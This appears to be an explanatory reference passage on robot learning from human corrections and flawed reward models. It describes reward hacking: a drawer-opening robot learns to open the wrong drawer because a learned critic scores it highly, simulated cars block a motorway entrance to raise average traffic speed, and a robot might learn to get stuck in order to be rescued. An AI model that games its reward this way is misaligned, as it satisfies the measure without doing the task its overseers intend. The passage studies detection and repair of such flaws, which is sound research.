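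Q-OIL therefore treats corrections as hints about what to try. It adds a bonus b to the value of an action taken by the person, but estimates everything that follows from the task reward alone:

target = r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

If the bonus spread backwards like an ordinary reward, it would also raise the values of the actions that got the robot stuck. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the last action before the person stepped in would gain 0.45, and the robot could learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. Keeping the task values separate prevents this. As interventions become rarer, the bonus affects less of the data, though the method also keeps a small imitation term.

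On physical robots, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than the alternatives, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. HIL-SERL again failed to learn with the practice it was given.

### When the reward is wrong

The success classifier in HIL-SERL is usually right more than 95 per cent of the time, and the researchers collect extra examples when it mistakes failures for successes. Other reward models make more serious mistakes. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes robots that learned from the judgements of general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The robots learned behaviour that the models rated as progress but that didn't solve the task.

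Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, a third team, examined one such case closely. A robot had to open the middle drawer. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that watches eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability of success. The robot trained in simulation, and the researchers then also tested its policies on a physical robot:

| Training | Simulation, right drawer | Simulation, wrong drawer | Physical robot, right drawer | Physical robot, wrong drawer |
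|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Reward from Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Reward for true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's scores seemed to have gone well, judging only by the success rate. Robometer also seemed accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but this fell to 54 per cent when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

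The wrong drawer didn't need to score higher than the right one to become more common. Before training, attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average and successes scored 0.64, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures achieved little. In a standard model of such training, each attempt's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward / β)

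where a smaller β means stronger training. If every attempt of a given type received that type's average score, the shares would change like this (the calculation is this reference's own):

| 1/β | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |

Both drawers gain at the expense of attempts that achieve little.

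Advice that only selects actions can't correct this. In a second version of the task, Robometer scored the wrong drawer at 0.70 and the right one at 0.63. A trainer could direct the robot to the right drawer every time, but once the trainer left, the reward would still be higher for the wrong one. When the reward is wrong, the trainer has to change it, and therefore the agent's goal.

Changing the reward may also take frequent feedback. Suppose that in this second version the trainer subtracts 0.5 each time they catch the robot opening the wrong drawer. If they catch more than 14 per cent of these attempts, the right drawer will score higher on average than the wrong one. But the robot will still open the wrong drawer increasingly often at first, unless that drawer's average score falls below the average for all attempts. At the starting rates, the trainer would have to catch about 86 per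 cent of the wrong-drawer attempts to achieve this.

### Repairing the reward instead

A person can avoid this constant supervision by repairing the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose the following method:

1. The agent trains on the flawed reward.
2. A person compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller, and says which are better.
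3. A neural network learns a correction, which is added to the flawed reward. It mainly lowers the reward for bad behaviour that scored too high, and changes little where the original reward agreed with the person.
4. The agent trains again on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

In one of four tests, self-driving cars had achieved a high average traffic speed by blocking a motorway entrance. The other three involved pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and watering tomatoes in a small grid. The method matched or beat every alternative in all four, and its agents outperformed the reference policies.

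However, a program made the comparisons using the true reward, which people can't write down. A single attempt in the insulin task has up to 5,760 steps, far more than a person could easily judge. Longer training on the repaired insulin reward eventually made performance worse, so the benefit of one round of repairs may not last.

In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues repaired the reward without human labels. After each attempt, they copied the simulation, returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its original place, and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 instead of 0.61. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

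This fix needs a simulator that can move objects back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

Someone also has to notice that a reward needs repair. Researchers usually find out by watching the trained agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight teams who described their process had revised their rewards by trial and error. A few attempts may not be enough to reveal the problem. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 25 per cent, a person would have to watch about 200 attempts before training and 200 after it.

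Luo and colleagues suggest checking the policy before training instead. A person labels 120 to 512 of the untrained policy's attempts and sees whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. In all nine of their studies, this correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and seven of the predictions were made before training began. The check uses far fewer attempts than the 5,040 in one training run, and the person doesn't have to choose any of the robot's actions.
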